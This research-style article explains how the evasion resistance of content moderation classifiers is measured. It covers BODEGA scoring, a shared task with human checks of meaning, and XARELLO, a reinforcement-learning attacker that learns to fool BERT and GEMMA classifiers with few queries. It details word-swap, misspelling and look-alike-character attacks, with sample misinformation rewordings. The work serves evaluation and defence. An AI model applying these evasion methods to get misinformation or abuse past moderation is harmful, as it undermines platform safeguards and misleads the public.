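# Measuring how hard content moderation classifiers are to evade: trained attackers, attack costs and updated defences

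## What a moderation classifier does and how its resistance to evasion is tested

Content moderation is the work of finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in one quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, which is far more than people can read. Platforms therefore leave much of the finding to classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort posts into rule-breaking and harmless. Some people who post rule-breaking content reword the text or alter the image until the classifier labels it harmless. Researchers measure how hard this is by attacking a classifier with altered posts, then recording how many get past and how much effort each one took. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier, and its robustness is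 its ability to keep classifying posts correctly under such an attack.

### From a score to a decision

A moderation classifier gives a post a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break a given rule. If *s*(*x*) is the score of post *x* and *t* is a chosen threshold, the classifier flags the post when *s*(*x*) > *t* and passes it otherwise. Researchers typically set *t* at 0.5, but a platform can choose any value and attach different actions to different ranges of the score. Meta described such an arrangement in *How We Review Content* (2020). When its systems rated a violation as nearly certain, they could remove the post without human review, and less certain cases went to human reviewers.

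According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. Meta uses the reviewers' decisions to train the model.

Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, a removed post may also add a strike to the author's account. For most violations, the first strike brings only a warning, and later strikes bring the loss of some features for longer periods, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. Beyond five strikes, the company may block the user from posting for 30 days at a time or remove the account, according to Meta's *Disabling accounts*. For the most serious material, such as child sexual exploitation, one post is enough for removal of the account. An author who tests rewordings on the platform therefore risks the account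 as well as the post.

A platform can respond to altered posts that score below the threshold by lowering it. The invented counts below illustrate the effect for a platform that receives 10,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts flagged (of 200) | Rule-breaking posts missed | Harmless posts flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
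| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 12 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 170 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 760 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 catches 70 more rule-breaking posts but also flags 748 more harmless ones. A harmless post that the classifier flags is a false positive, and a rule-breaking post that it passes is a false negative. False positives increase so quickly because harmless posts outnumber rule-breaking ones by 49 to 1. At the lowest threshold, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 8% of harmless posts, but four in five of its flags are still wrong.

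Real platforms operate at some point on a curve like this one. Meta reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. When Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, announced that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking a post down, he called the change a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". In October 2026 Meta's oversight board, which independently reviews the company's moderation, still found repeated cases of both errors, wrongful removal and missing enforcement, around elections in the United States and Brazil (The Korea Times, *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation*, 2026).

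A classifier that flags nearly everything is very hard to evade but useless, so a robustness score means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker tries to move a post to the other side of the classifier's threshold without changing its message. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example. Someone who wants to start a panic posts the false headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!" A platform that has dealt with similar claims before will probably block it. The poster then changes "approaching" to "coming", which leaves the false alarm intact. If the classifier now passes the headline, the new version is an adversarial example, a post altered so that the classifier's decision changes while the meaning, and so the correct label,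 stays the same. The headline is invented, but similar messages circulated in a large misinformation campaign in Poland in 2020.

The same paper introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. In one experiment, a small neural network trained to recognise propaganda in single sentences labelled one sentence as propaganda with 94.76% confidence. The sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and praised the Trump administration's firmness with Russia. An attack program tried 26 rewordings, and replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the label to "no propaganda", with 54.65% confidence. The propaganda score had dropped from about 0.95 to about 0.45, just under the usual threshold.

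The altered text keeps the loaded phrase, so the label probably still holds, but "given" turns a concession into a reason, so the meaning may have changed. BODEGA allows for such doubts by grading how similar each altered text is to its original. Platforms also have to judge whether an altered copy still means the same thing. Meta gives the example of an image with a false claim about public health, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and an almost identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. Software that ignores small differences will remove the accurate version, while software that is too sensitive to them will miss the screenshot.

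### Why test accuracy does not answer the question

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by holding back some of the labelled examples during training and counting how many it then gets right. This works if future posts resemble the held-back ones, but fails when people write their posts to evade the classifier. Researchers first had to deal with this problem in spam filtering, where spammers had learned to pad their emails with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated the contest as a game between a filter and an adversary, each with its own costs. They pointed out that methods for data that drift over time do not solve the problem, because those methods do not account for drift that depends on the classifier itself.

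Their filter was a naive Bayes model, the standard choice at the time, and it is simple enough to show the attack at work. Each word *w* contributes a number to the score,

log [ P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate) ],

which is positive if the word is more typical of spam and negative if it is more typical of ordinary mail. The filter adds up the contributions, adds a term for how common spam is overall, and compares the total with its threshold. The amount by which a spam message exceeds the threshold is its gap. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, and leaves the message alone if those changes would cost more than getting through is worth. In the simplest version of the experiment the adversary could add up to 20 words and remove none, so the best plan was to add the most innocent-looking words first.

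The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. On unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of 96.7%. After the adversary added its words, the filter missed all 481 spam messages. When the adversary swapped words for synonyms instead, the filter missed 408. Accuracy after the first attack was still 83.3% because most of the messages were legitimate, and a filter that let every message through would have scored 83.4%.

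Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter to counter this adversary, using knowledge of its costs and method. The filter missed only 93 of the padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail. The researchers treated blocking legitimate mail as a more serious error than missing spam, penalising it 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily. As that penalty rose, the ordinary filter's misses on unaltered mail increased from 94 to 165.

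Accuracy figures for current systems have the same limitation. In November 2026 a Meta spokesperson said the company's newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators on average and catch 10% more violations, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Even if both averages are right, they don't measure how many posts would get through if users rewrote them to evade these systems.

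### What the attacker can see

The adversary in the 2004 experiments knew everything about the filter, including the weight of each word. Researchers call this white-box access, or full knowledge. An attacker with this access to a neural network can directly calculate which parts of a post raise the score most and change them.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about a filter. Their attacker had only decision feedback, meaning it could send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. The attack began with one spam message and one legitimate message, found a disguise for the spam that passed, and then kept removing or combining changes as long as the result still passed. In more than half of the runs, the final disguise added or obscured at most 17% more words than the smallest disguise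 possible, and in the worst case 50% more. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word whose change flipped the verdict, which were 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other. Lowd and Meek had set both filters' thresholds in advance to give a false positive rate of 10% on the legitimate mail in the test set. Hiding the weights of these simple filters therefore protected them rather little from an attacker who could keep sending test messages.

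Score feedback lies between the two. The attacker sees the score behind each verdict, which helps a great deal. If an edit lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80 without changing the verdict, an attacker with decision feedback learns only that the edit failed, but one who sees the score knows to keep it and look for the next edit.

Przybyła and colleagues give the attacker in BODEGA partial knowledge of the victim classifier, a setting they call grey-box. The attacker has the classifier's training data, a general description of its design, and its verdict and score for any text, but not its weights. They rejected full knowledge because platforms seldom publish their models and probably update them often. They also thought it too restrictive to assume no knowledge, since developers tend to build on the same few popular language models and an outsider can make a good guess at the design.

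The second argument supports telling the attacker about the classifier's design, but not revealing its scores, as BODEGA does. Przybyła and colleagues concede that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation and do not currently offer unlimited queries with numerical answers, though they thought regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act might change this. BODEGA's success rates are therefore best read as results for a well-informed attacker.

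### Which changed verdicts count

An attack can also be defined by the mistakes it is meant to cause. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever it changes the classifier's verdict. This includes getting a harmless post flagged, or altering a rule-breaking post that the classifier had missed so that it is now caught. Both show that the classifier is brittle, but neither helps someone trying to publish forbidden material.

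In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a particular outcome. In BODEGA, the attacker starts only with non-credible texts that the classifier correctly flagged, and succeeds if the altered version passes. An author whose post the platform has just blocked is in the same position.

The choice between targeted and untargeted tests affects the results considerably. Across BODEGA's four tasks, 29% to 51% of the texts are non-credible, so about half to seven tenths of the effort in an untargeted test goes to texts that a rule-breaker has no reason to change. In the experiments, which used models released before 2025, targeted attacks were harder than untargeted ones for fact checking and, against three of the four classifiers attacked, for partisan news. They were easier for propaganda and rumours. There is therefore no simple way to correct an untargeted success rate, because it could overstate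 or understate the threat.

### Frozen classifiers and live defences

A query is one submission of a text or image to the victim classifier to see its response. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for one post. BODEGA sets no budget and records the number of queries used, because services differ widely in how many attempts they allow, and because an attacker who has the training data can build a private substitute for the classifier and query it without limit.

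Nearly all such tests attack a frozen classifier, whose weights, threshold and rules stay the same from the first query to the last. Two attack methods can be compared only if they face the same target, and freezing the classifier also lets other researchers repeat the test later. It also means that whatever the attacker learns from one query is still true at the next.

A live defence is the whole system that a platform operates. It consists of a classifier that the platform updates, along with query limits, monitoring, human review and account penalties. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta says that it continuously evaluates every deployed model and can adjust it quickly when problems appear, while people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr,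 2023) studies decision-feedback attacks on image classifiers and assumes a similar system, which logs what users submit and can slow down or shut out a suspicious account. In such a system, a flagged query is one that the classifier labels as rule-breaking, and it may bring a penalty even if the label is wrong. For example, a photograph of a puppy is a flagged query if the classifier mistakes it for something indecent.

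Other parts of a live defence can react to information that a text classifier doesn't receive, and they also make errors. When Meta apologised in October 2026 for deactivating the Instagram account of the protest movement No Kings, its spokesman blamed automated systems that had responded to very frequent posts, shares or comments, according to The Korea Times. Someone sending hundreds of test posts from one account might trigger similar systems, whatever the posts contained.

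Spam researchers noticed early that testing a classifier in isolation leaves a lot out. Fawcett argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that treating filtering as a stand-alone text classification task addresses only part of the problem, because a working filter receives mail over time and serves a person who reads it. Lowd and Meek tested their attack only on fixed filters, and ended by asking how it would fare against a frequently retrained filter and whether an attack that defeats a classifier today would be of any use tomorrow.

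## When an altered post counts as a successful evasion

The query counts of two attacks are comparable only if the attacks achieve the same thing. SCPN, one of the eight attack programs that Przybyła and colleagues ran in BODEGA, rewrites the whole text with a paraphrasing model. On partisan news articles, it changed the classifier's verdict 82% of the time and used about 12 queries per article. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces single words with others that a language model suggests, changed the verdict 90% of the time and used 910 queries per article. However, SCPN's output had almost nothing in common with the original articles. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.09 for similarity of meaning and 0.02 for similarity of spelling. The rewritten text would be useless to someone who wanted to publish the article, and they could have got a harmless verdict without any queries by posting unrelated,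 harmless text.

An altered post counts as a successful evasion if the classifier caught the original, rule-breaking post but passes the altered version, and both versions have the same meaning. A program can check the verdicts by running the classifier on both versions. Deciding whether the meaning is the same requires a judgement about language, and researchers make that judgement in quite different ways, which greatly affects their results.

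### Limiting the change or grading it

The usual method limits how much the attacker may change, for example by requiring a minimum similarity to the original, and counts the changed verdicts within that limit. This gives a simple percentage, but it depends on the limit the researcher picks. Suppose an attack changes the verdict on 90 of 100 posts, and 70 of those 90 have a similarity of at least 0.8 but only 40 reach 0.9. The success rate is then 70% with a limit of 0.8 and 40% with a limit of 0.9. Przybyła and colleagues saw no easy way to pick a limit that guarantees the label stays valid. They asked, for instance, how many word swaps a real news article can take before it loses its credibility.

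BODEGA instead counts every alteration that changes the verdict, weighted by its similarity to the original. This avoids an arbitrary similarity cutoff, but the resulting average is harder to interpret. On partisan news, the attacks BAE and PWWS scored 0.36 and 0.37, although BAE changed 60% of the verdicts and PWWS changed 79%. The scores were close because PWWS damaged the meaning more. A platform can't tell from the combined score how many blocked posts could get through, so Przybyła and colleagues also report each part of the score separately.

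### The BODEGA score

For an original text *x* and its altered version *x*\*, the score is

BODEGA(*x*, *x*\*) = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

The confusion term is 1 if the classifier's verdict changed and 0 if it didn't. The other two terms lie between 0 and 1. An attack's overall result is the mean over all the texts it tried to alter, counting failures as zero.

BODEGA measures semantic similarity with BLEURT, a neural network usually used to grade machine translations against a reference translation. BLEURT works on single sentences, so for longer texts BODEGA splits both versions into sentences, pairs the most similar ones and averages the BLEURT scores of the pairs.

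Character similarity is

1 − *L* / max(|*x*|, |*x*\*|),

where *L* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, and |*x*| is the length of *x* in characters. This term is useful for visual tricks such as writing "ca||" for "call", which a reader may not notice.

The propaganda sentence in which BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" has 131 characters. Turning one word into the other takes 6 edits, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.954. The verdict changed, so confusion is 1. With an invented semantic similarity of 0.85, the score would be 1 × 0.85 × 0.954, or about 0.81. A reader who thinks the swap changed the meaning might put the semantic similarity at 0.5, which would lower the score to about 0.48. When an attack changes only a word or two, the character similarity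 stays close to 1, so the score depends almost entirely on the semantic similarity.

BODEGA applies the same formula to four tasks. The average lengths in the table come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025), which uses the same data.

| Task | What the classifier reads | The text is non-credible if | Average length |
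|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | A news article | journalists rated its publisher as hyperpartisan | 709 words |
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | it overlaps a passage that experts marked as a propaganda technique | 24 words |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | the evidence refutes the claim | 41 words |
| Rumours | A Twitter post with its replies | the post came from an unreliable source | 320 words |

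The last condition determines how much an attacker can change. An article from a hyperpartisan publisher keeps its label even if some of its facts change, but changing one digit can make a false claim true.

### Two hard cases

One of the fact-checking texts contained the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986, along with evidence that gave the same year. BERT-ATTACK changed the year in the claim to 1987, which made the claim false. The altered text differed from the original by one character in about 260, for a character similarity of 0.996, and was among the 20 best-scoring examples in its task. If the classifier had accepted the original claim, it was right to reject the altered one, but BODEGA recorded this as a successful attack.

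The other case is a long news article reporting that the Syrian government had regained control of all of east Aleppo. The attack changed "east" to "south" in one sentence. This introduced an error, but the headline and several hundred other words still conveyed the article's message, so the author would have lost very little.

BODEGA averages semantic similarity over sentences, which suits the second case only by luck, because the average doesn't depend on which sentence was altered. If 19 sentences in a 20-sentence article are unchanged and score 1, and the altered one scores 0.2, the article scores 0.96, even if the altered sentence had contained the only allegation that broke the rules.

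### A manual check of the best-scoring examples

To check whether high BODEGA scores match human judgement, Przybyła and colleagues read 80 altered texts, the 20 highest-scoring from each of four tasks. All came from untargeted BERT-ATTACK attacks on the weakest of the four classifiers. The researchers judged that 66 of the 80 had kept the original meaning well enough. A typical success replaced "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage in Puerto Rico.

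Of the 14 failures, 8 were in rumours, 5 in fact checking, 1 in partisan news and none in propaganda. In a rumour thread, changing a word or two in the first post can alter the meaning of the whole thread, because the replies tend to drift off topic and don't repeat what the post said.

The 82.5% figure does not show how often an ordinary successful attack keeps the meaning, because the researchers chose the examples by the same score they were checking. BERT-ATTACK changed the verdict on between 62% and 90% of the roughly 400 texts in each task, averaged over the four classifiers, so the 20 texts chosen per task represent only about the top 6% to 8% of its successes. For rumours, its average semantic similarity was only 0.42, and even among the 20 highest-scoring examples, 8 had lost their meaning.

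### The InCrediblAE shared task

A test on randomly chosen examples followed in 2024, when the organisers of a research competition called InCrediblAE invited teams to attack misinformation classifiers. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and results. The organisers used BODEGA's four tasks and added a fifth, tweets with false claims about COVID-19. Six teams attacked three classifiers in each task. One of the three, which the teams first saw a week before the deadline, was a language model that the organisers had trained partly on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. The official ranking was based on the average BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and classifier.

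The organisers then randomly drew 100 of each team's successful attacks on the surprise classifier in the fact-checking task. One participant and one organiser read each of the 600 pairs of original and altered text, with the differences highlighted, and decided whether the alteration had kept the meaning, changed it or produced nonsense. A third person settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa for the first two readers was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

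The table compares the automatic results for this one combination with the human verdicts.

| Team | Main method | Verdicts changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning kept, according to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Replacing or removing words | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |
| OpenFact | Replacing words | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, splitting words | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
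| Palöri | Replacing words | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, replacing words | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |

The human ranking almost reverses the automatic one. The rank correlation between the BODEGA score and the readers' verdicts is −0.94, where −1 would be an exact reversal. However, the BODEGA score also reflects how often an attack worked, while the readers saw only attacks that had worked. Semantic similarity alone is a fairer comparison, and it has practically no rank correlation with the readers' verdicts (0.09). Six teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the measure failed seriously if it gave a similarity of 0.84 to texts of which only 7% kept their meaning.

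Multiplying the share of changed verdicts by the share of texts that kept their meaning gives a more useful success rate. It is about 65% for MMU_NLP, 62% for TurQUaz, 50% for SINAI and 7% for TextTrojaners. TextTrojaners used about five and a half times as many queries per text as TurQUaz (499 against 91), but nearly fifty times as many per changed verdict that also kept the meaning (roughly 7,100 against 146).

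These percentages don't carry over to other kinds of content. The organisers chose fact checking for the human evaluation because they expected automatic measures to have the most trouble there, and BODEGA's manual check had found no failures among the best propaganda examples. The near-perfect results for look-alike characters also need some caution, because readers were comparing meanings with the original in front of them. As Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge, people may find a post full of oddly shaped letters suspicious and ignore it, and the competition did not measure that.

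### Why the similarity score missed the changes

Many of the altered claims had a different year, place or name, which usually changes the answer in a fact-checking task but leaves the rest of the sentence the same. Przybyła and colleagues had chosen BLEURT for BODEGA partly because its training included contradictions, which should have helped it detect small edits that reverse the meaning. They had also tried two other similarity measures, and none was clearly best.

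Research on machine translation had already pointed to this weakness. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) introduced one controlled error at a time into translated sentences and tested whether 14 measures, including BLEURT, scored the damaged version lower. Neural-network measures did far better than those that count shared words or characters, but the measures sometimes failed to separate trivial slips, such as a missing full stop, from a wrong number or gender. *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) describes BLEURT and a similar measure, COMET, as sometimes unreliable on names and numbers. Simple counts of shared words react to such errors, although they agree less well with human judgement overall.

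One possible reason is that translation systems rarely make these mistakes, so the measures' training data contains few of them. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) reports retraining COMET on translations with deliberately wrong numbers and names to fix this, but the retrained version was still less sensitive to these errors than simpler non-neural measures. Attack programs, however, make such changes all the time, because changing a name or year is often the easiest way to change the classifier's verdict.

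The attacks can also exploit the measure. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes the program that the TextTrojaners team had entered, which collects several alterations that change the classifier's verdict and keeps the one with the highest BLEURT score. Choosing examples this way favours texts that BLEURT overrates. A language model supplies replacement words that fit the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. Fazla and colleagues think this explains why readers found a changed meaning in 63% of the team's examples. They suspect that much of the 30% that made no sense resulted from the program deleting words.

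### Checks by people and by language models since 2025

After the shared task, Przybyła and colleagues no longer relied on automatic scores alone when they evaluated their 2025 attack, TREPAT, which uses a language model to rephrase the text. They gave two linguists 350 original texts, each with two altered versions in random order, one from TREPAT and one from the strongest older attack. The linguists chose which version better kept the meaning and, separately, which sounded more natural. They preferred TREPAT for meaning in 64% to 75% of the clear decisions, depending on the task, but for naturalness in only 40% to 59%. On the texts both judged, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness, compared with 50% expected by chance.

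The guidelines, which appear in the paper's 2024 version, show why there were two questions. In one example, replacing "destroy" with "save" sounds more natural than replacing it with "knock", but reverses the meaning. A preference test like this can be used to rank attacks but not to count successful evasions, because even the better of two versions may fail to keep the original meaning.

Another option is to check whether the correct label still applies, however much the wording has changed. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model rewrite true and false claims using 23 rhetorical techniques. One false claim became the slogan "Step aside for a new era: Horsford hands the baton in 2009!" The slogan was still false but scored only 0.45 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity, so requiring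 a minimum similarity score would probably have excluded a valid attack. An annotator who saw the evidence but not the original claims labelled a sample of 690 rewritten claims as true, false or impossible to judge. Leite and colleagues dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. With the other 15, about 90% of the claims kept their label, 8% became too vague to judge and under 2% switched between true and false.

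An error rate of one in ten is tolerable when the attacker picks a technique at random. But the strongest attacker in the study tries all 15 rewritings of a claim and picks the one that misleads the classifier most. If the failures were independent, about four in five claims would have at least one rewriting that had lost its label, and this attacker could pick it. Some of its near-total success against classifiers that see only the claim may therefore come from rewritten claims that no longer have a clear answer.

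The choice of comparison texts can also make an attack look more successful than it is. In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), three experts judged whether two texts stated the same fact, and were right in 87% to 94% of cases. But half of the 200 pairs were randomly chosen texts, which are easy to tell apart. If the experts made all their mistakes on the other 100 pairs, which matched an original with its altered version, they judged that between 12 and 26 of the altered texts no longer stated the original fact.

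For posts that are abusive or advertise something forbidden, it may be enough that readers still understand the message. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, therefore count an attack on a moderation system as successful only if people still recognise the harmful content. This condition is looser than requiring the post to keep its exact meaning, and a post can meet it while looking very strange.

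Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers now leave the check to a language model. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots, a language model judged whether rewordings kept their meaning. It agreed with two human annotators (kappas of 0.68 and 0.64) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63). This result comes from 150 examples, however, and may not hold for more heavily distorted text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studied attempts to make chatbots produce harmful answers, reports that language models that judge harmfulness well on ordinary text can become unreliable on text that an attack has distorted.

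Evidence from moderation supports the same conclusion. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewritten post as a success only if a language model can still recognise the harmful intent. The paper compared the model's decisions with human ones on 438 posts that had passed moderation. Of the 272 posts the model accepted, 44 had lost their harmful meaning. The model also rejected 128 of the 356 posts that people still recognised as harmful, so on balance this check undercounts successful evasions. This is probably because a disguise that gets past one language model often works on the checking model too.

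## Attackers trained against a frozen classifier

Most attack programs find the words in a post that most affect the classifier's decision, try replacements, and keep the ones that lower the score. They then start from scratch on the next post. By contrast, people who post rule-breaking material every day learn which words get posts blocked and which substitutes pass, so the next post takes fewer attempts. Researchers imitate them by training an attacker against one frozen classifier before measuring how easily the attacker evades it.

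### Searching afresh for each post

BERT-ATTACK had the best overall results of the eight attacks in BODEGA. It hides one word of the post at a time and measures how much the victim classifier's score changes. For example, if hiding "hysteria" lowers a propaganda score from 0.95 to 0.70, while hiding "Russia" lowers it only to 0.94, the program tries to replace "hysteria" first. It gets substitutes from BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts which words fit a context, and keeps replacing words until the verdict changes or it has no replacements left to try.

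DeepWordBug also looks for influential words, but misspells them by changing, removing, inserting or reordering characters. A reader will still understand "cuases" as "causes", but the classifier may not recognise it.

The genetic method works on many versions of the post at once, each with different words replaced by near neighbours in GloVe, a collection of word representations in which words with similar uses lie close together. The program keeps the versions that come closest to changing the verdict, combines them, adds new replacements and repeats.

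The table shows the share of verdicts each attack changed in BODEGA's untargeted test and its average number of queries per text. The figures are averages over four victim classifiers, all from before 2025.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | DeepWordBug | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 90%, 910 queries | 33%, 391 queries | 81%, 1,741 queries |
| Propaganda | 72%, 76 queries | 26%, 27 queries | 84%, 887 queries |
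| Fact checking | 83%, 153 queries | 31%, 54 queries | 77%, 846 queries |
| Rumours | 62%, 860 queries | 19%, 236 queries | 53%, 2,605 queries |

The genetic method changed more verdicts than BERT-ATTACK only on propaganda, where the texts are single sentences, and it needed almost twelve times as many queries. Przybyła and colleagues concluded that such an extensive search becomes impractical on long texts. DeepWordBug uses fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK but fails more often. Dividing the queries by the share of changed verdicts gives about 105 queries per changed verdict for both methods on propaganda, and figures within 20% of each other on the other tasks.

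Researchers are still developing this kind of search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) introduces GAversary, an evolutionary attack on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In one example, it replaced "tears" with "crying", while an older attack chose "greed". The newer attack finds better substitutes, but it still starts its search from scratch for each text.

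### How XARELLO learns

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (*Know Thine Enemy*, 2024) built an attacker called XARELLO that learns from its attacks on earlier texts. They had in mind organisations such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation on a large scale and can learn over time what a platform's moderation misses.

XARELLO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, without being shown correct answers. The agent acts on an environment, which here consists of a text and the victim classifier.

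The *state* is the information the agent has when it makes a choice. In XARELLO, the state consists of the current text, split into tokens (whole words or fragments of words), and the victim's classification of the original text.

In XARELLO, an *action* replaces one token with one of 20 candidates that BERT suggests for that position, so a 30-token sentence has 600 possible actions. The longest text XARELLO can handle, at 512 tokens, has 10,240. XARELLO can't insert or delete words, because that would add more possible actions.

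The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. A replacement that changes the verdict earns 1. Any other replacement earns

(*p*<sub>new</sub> − *p*<sub>old</sub>) × (1 − 2*f*),

where *p*<sub>old</sub> and *p*<sub>new</sub> are the victim's scores before and after the replacement, and *f* is its verdict on the original text, 1 for non-credible and 0 for credible. If the victim flagged the original, the second factor is −1, so a falling score gives a positive reward. Lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.80 earns 0.15, and raising it to 0.97 earns −0.02. If the next replacement lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the verdict changes and the reward is 1.

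One replacement is rarely enough, so the agent also has to judge which edits will help later ones succeed. It estimates a *Q-value* for each action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted future rewards it expects if it keeps choosing the action with the highest estimated value. XARELLO's discount is 0.5. If a replacement gives a reward of 0.15 and the best next action has an estimated value of 0.8, the replacement's Q-value should be 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If the agent had estimated 0.30, it raises that estimate.

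A neural network, the *Q-network*, makes these estimates. It contains another copy of BERT, which reads the current text and produces 768 numbers for each token position. The network joins these to 300 numbers that represent a candidate replacement, compresses the result to 8 numbers and turns those into a single Q-value. The last step has two versions, one for texts the victim originally flagged and one for texts it passed. The network evaluates every possible replacement in a single run.

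An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never test its low estimates. It needs *exploration*, which means sometimes choosing at random. XARELLO begins with only random choices, steadily reduces their share to 10% over the first 30% of training, and keeps it there. It also lowers the value of replacements it has already tried on the same text, so that it doesn't keep repeating them.

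Przybyła and colleagues call this training the adaptation phase. In each attempt, or *episode*, XARELLO makes up to five replacements in a text, stopping early if the verdict changes. It runs five episodes in a row on each text, restoring the original each time. One pass through all the texts is an *epoch*, and the adaptation phase lasts 20 epochs, which can take as many as 1.6 million queries. The agent stores up to 4,000 past steps and learns from random samples of them. After each epoch, the researchers test it on 400 texts that it doesn't learn from. They use the version that needs the fewest steps on these texts in the attack.

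XARELLO stops learning in the attack phase. For each new text, it always picks the replacement with the highest Q-value. It runs 10 episodes of up to 5 replacements, then 5 of up to 10, 2 of up to 25 and 1 of up to 50. It therefore tries small alterations before larger ones, and makes at most 200 replacements per text. These limits are five times higher for news articles and rumour threads.

### Three victims, four tasks and an untrained control

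The researchers used BODEGA's four tasks and three victim classifiers. The first was a BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads a text in both directions, which they trained from scratch for each task. The other two were BERT and the 2-billion-parameter version of GEMMA, a language model that Google released in 2024, both fine-tuned for each task. BERT also supplied the replacement words and formed part of the Q-network. The researchers adapted XARELLO separately to each of the 12 combinations of task and victim, using between 1,670 and 3,200 texts. The final attacks used about 400 other texts per task.

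To find out whether any advantage over BERT-ATTACK came from learning or from XARELLO's search method, Przybyła and colleagues also tested a version that followed the same attack procedure but skipped the adaptation phase. The results below are for untargeted attacks on the BERT victim.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO without adaptation | XARELLO after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 69.7%, 80.2 queries | 76.9%, 89.8 queries | 96.2%, 30.2 queries |
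| Fact checking | 77.0%, 146.7 queries | 86.2%, 74.1 queries | 99.5%, 7.4 queries |
| Rumours | 43.9%, 774.3 queries | 33.3%, 763.5 queries | 43.6%, 631.7 queries |
| Partisan news | 96.5%, 648.4 queries | 56.0%, 599.8 queries | 58.3%, 564.4 queries |

The largest gain was in fact checking, where XARELLO changed nearly every verdict with 7.4 queries per text, compared with 146.7 for BERT-ATTACK. Its BODEGA score was also higher, at 0.773 against 0.535. The control, which used XARELLO's search procedure without the adaptation phase, needed 74.1 queries per text, about half as many as BERT-ATTACK. Adaptation reduced that number by another factor of ten.

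Averaged over the four tasks, XARELLO's BODEGA score was 0.678 against the BiLSTM, 0.463 against BERT and 0.578 against GEMMA. BERT-ATTACK scored 0.513, 0.436 and 0.468, so XARELLO's lead was small against BERT and considerable against the other two classifiers. Without adaptation, XARELLO scored lower than BERT-ATTACK against all three.

XARELLO also did well in targeted attacks, which use only non-credible texts that the victim classifier had caught. On fact checking, it got every text past BERT with an average of 8.1 queries, while BERT-ATTACK got 62% past with 207. On rumours, it got every text past GEMMA with 46 queries, while BERT-ATTACK got 93% past with 259.

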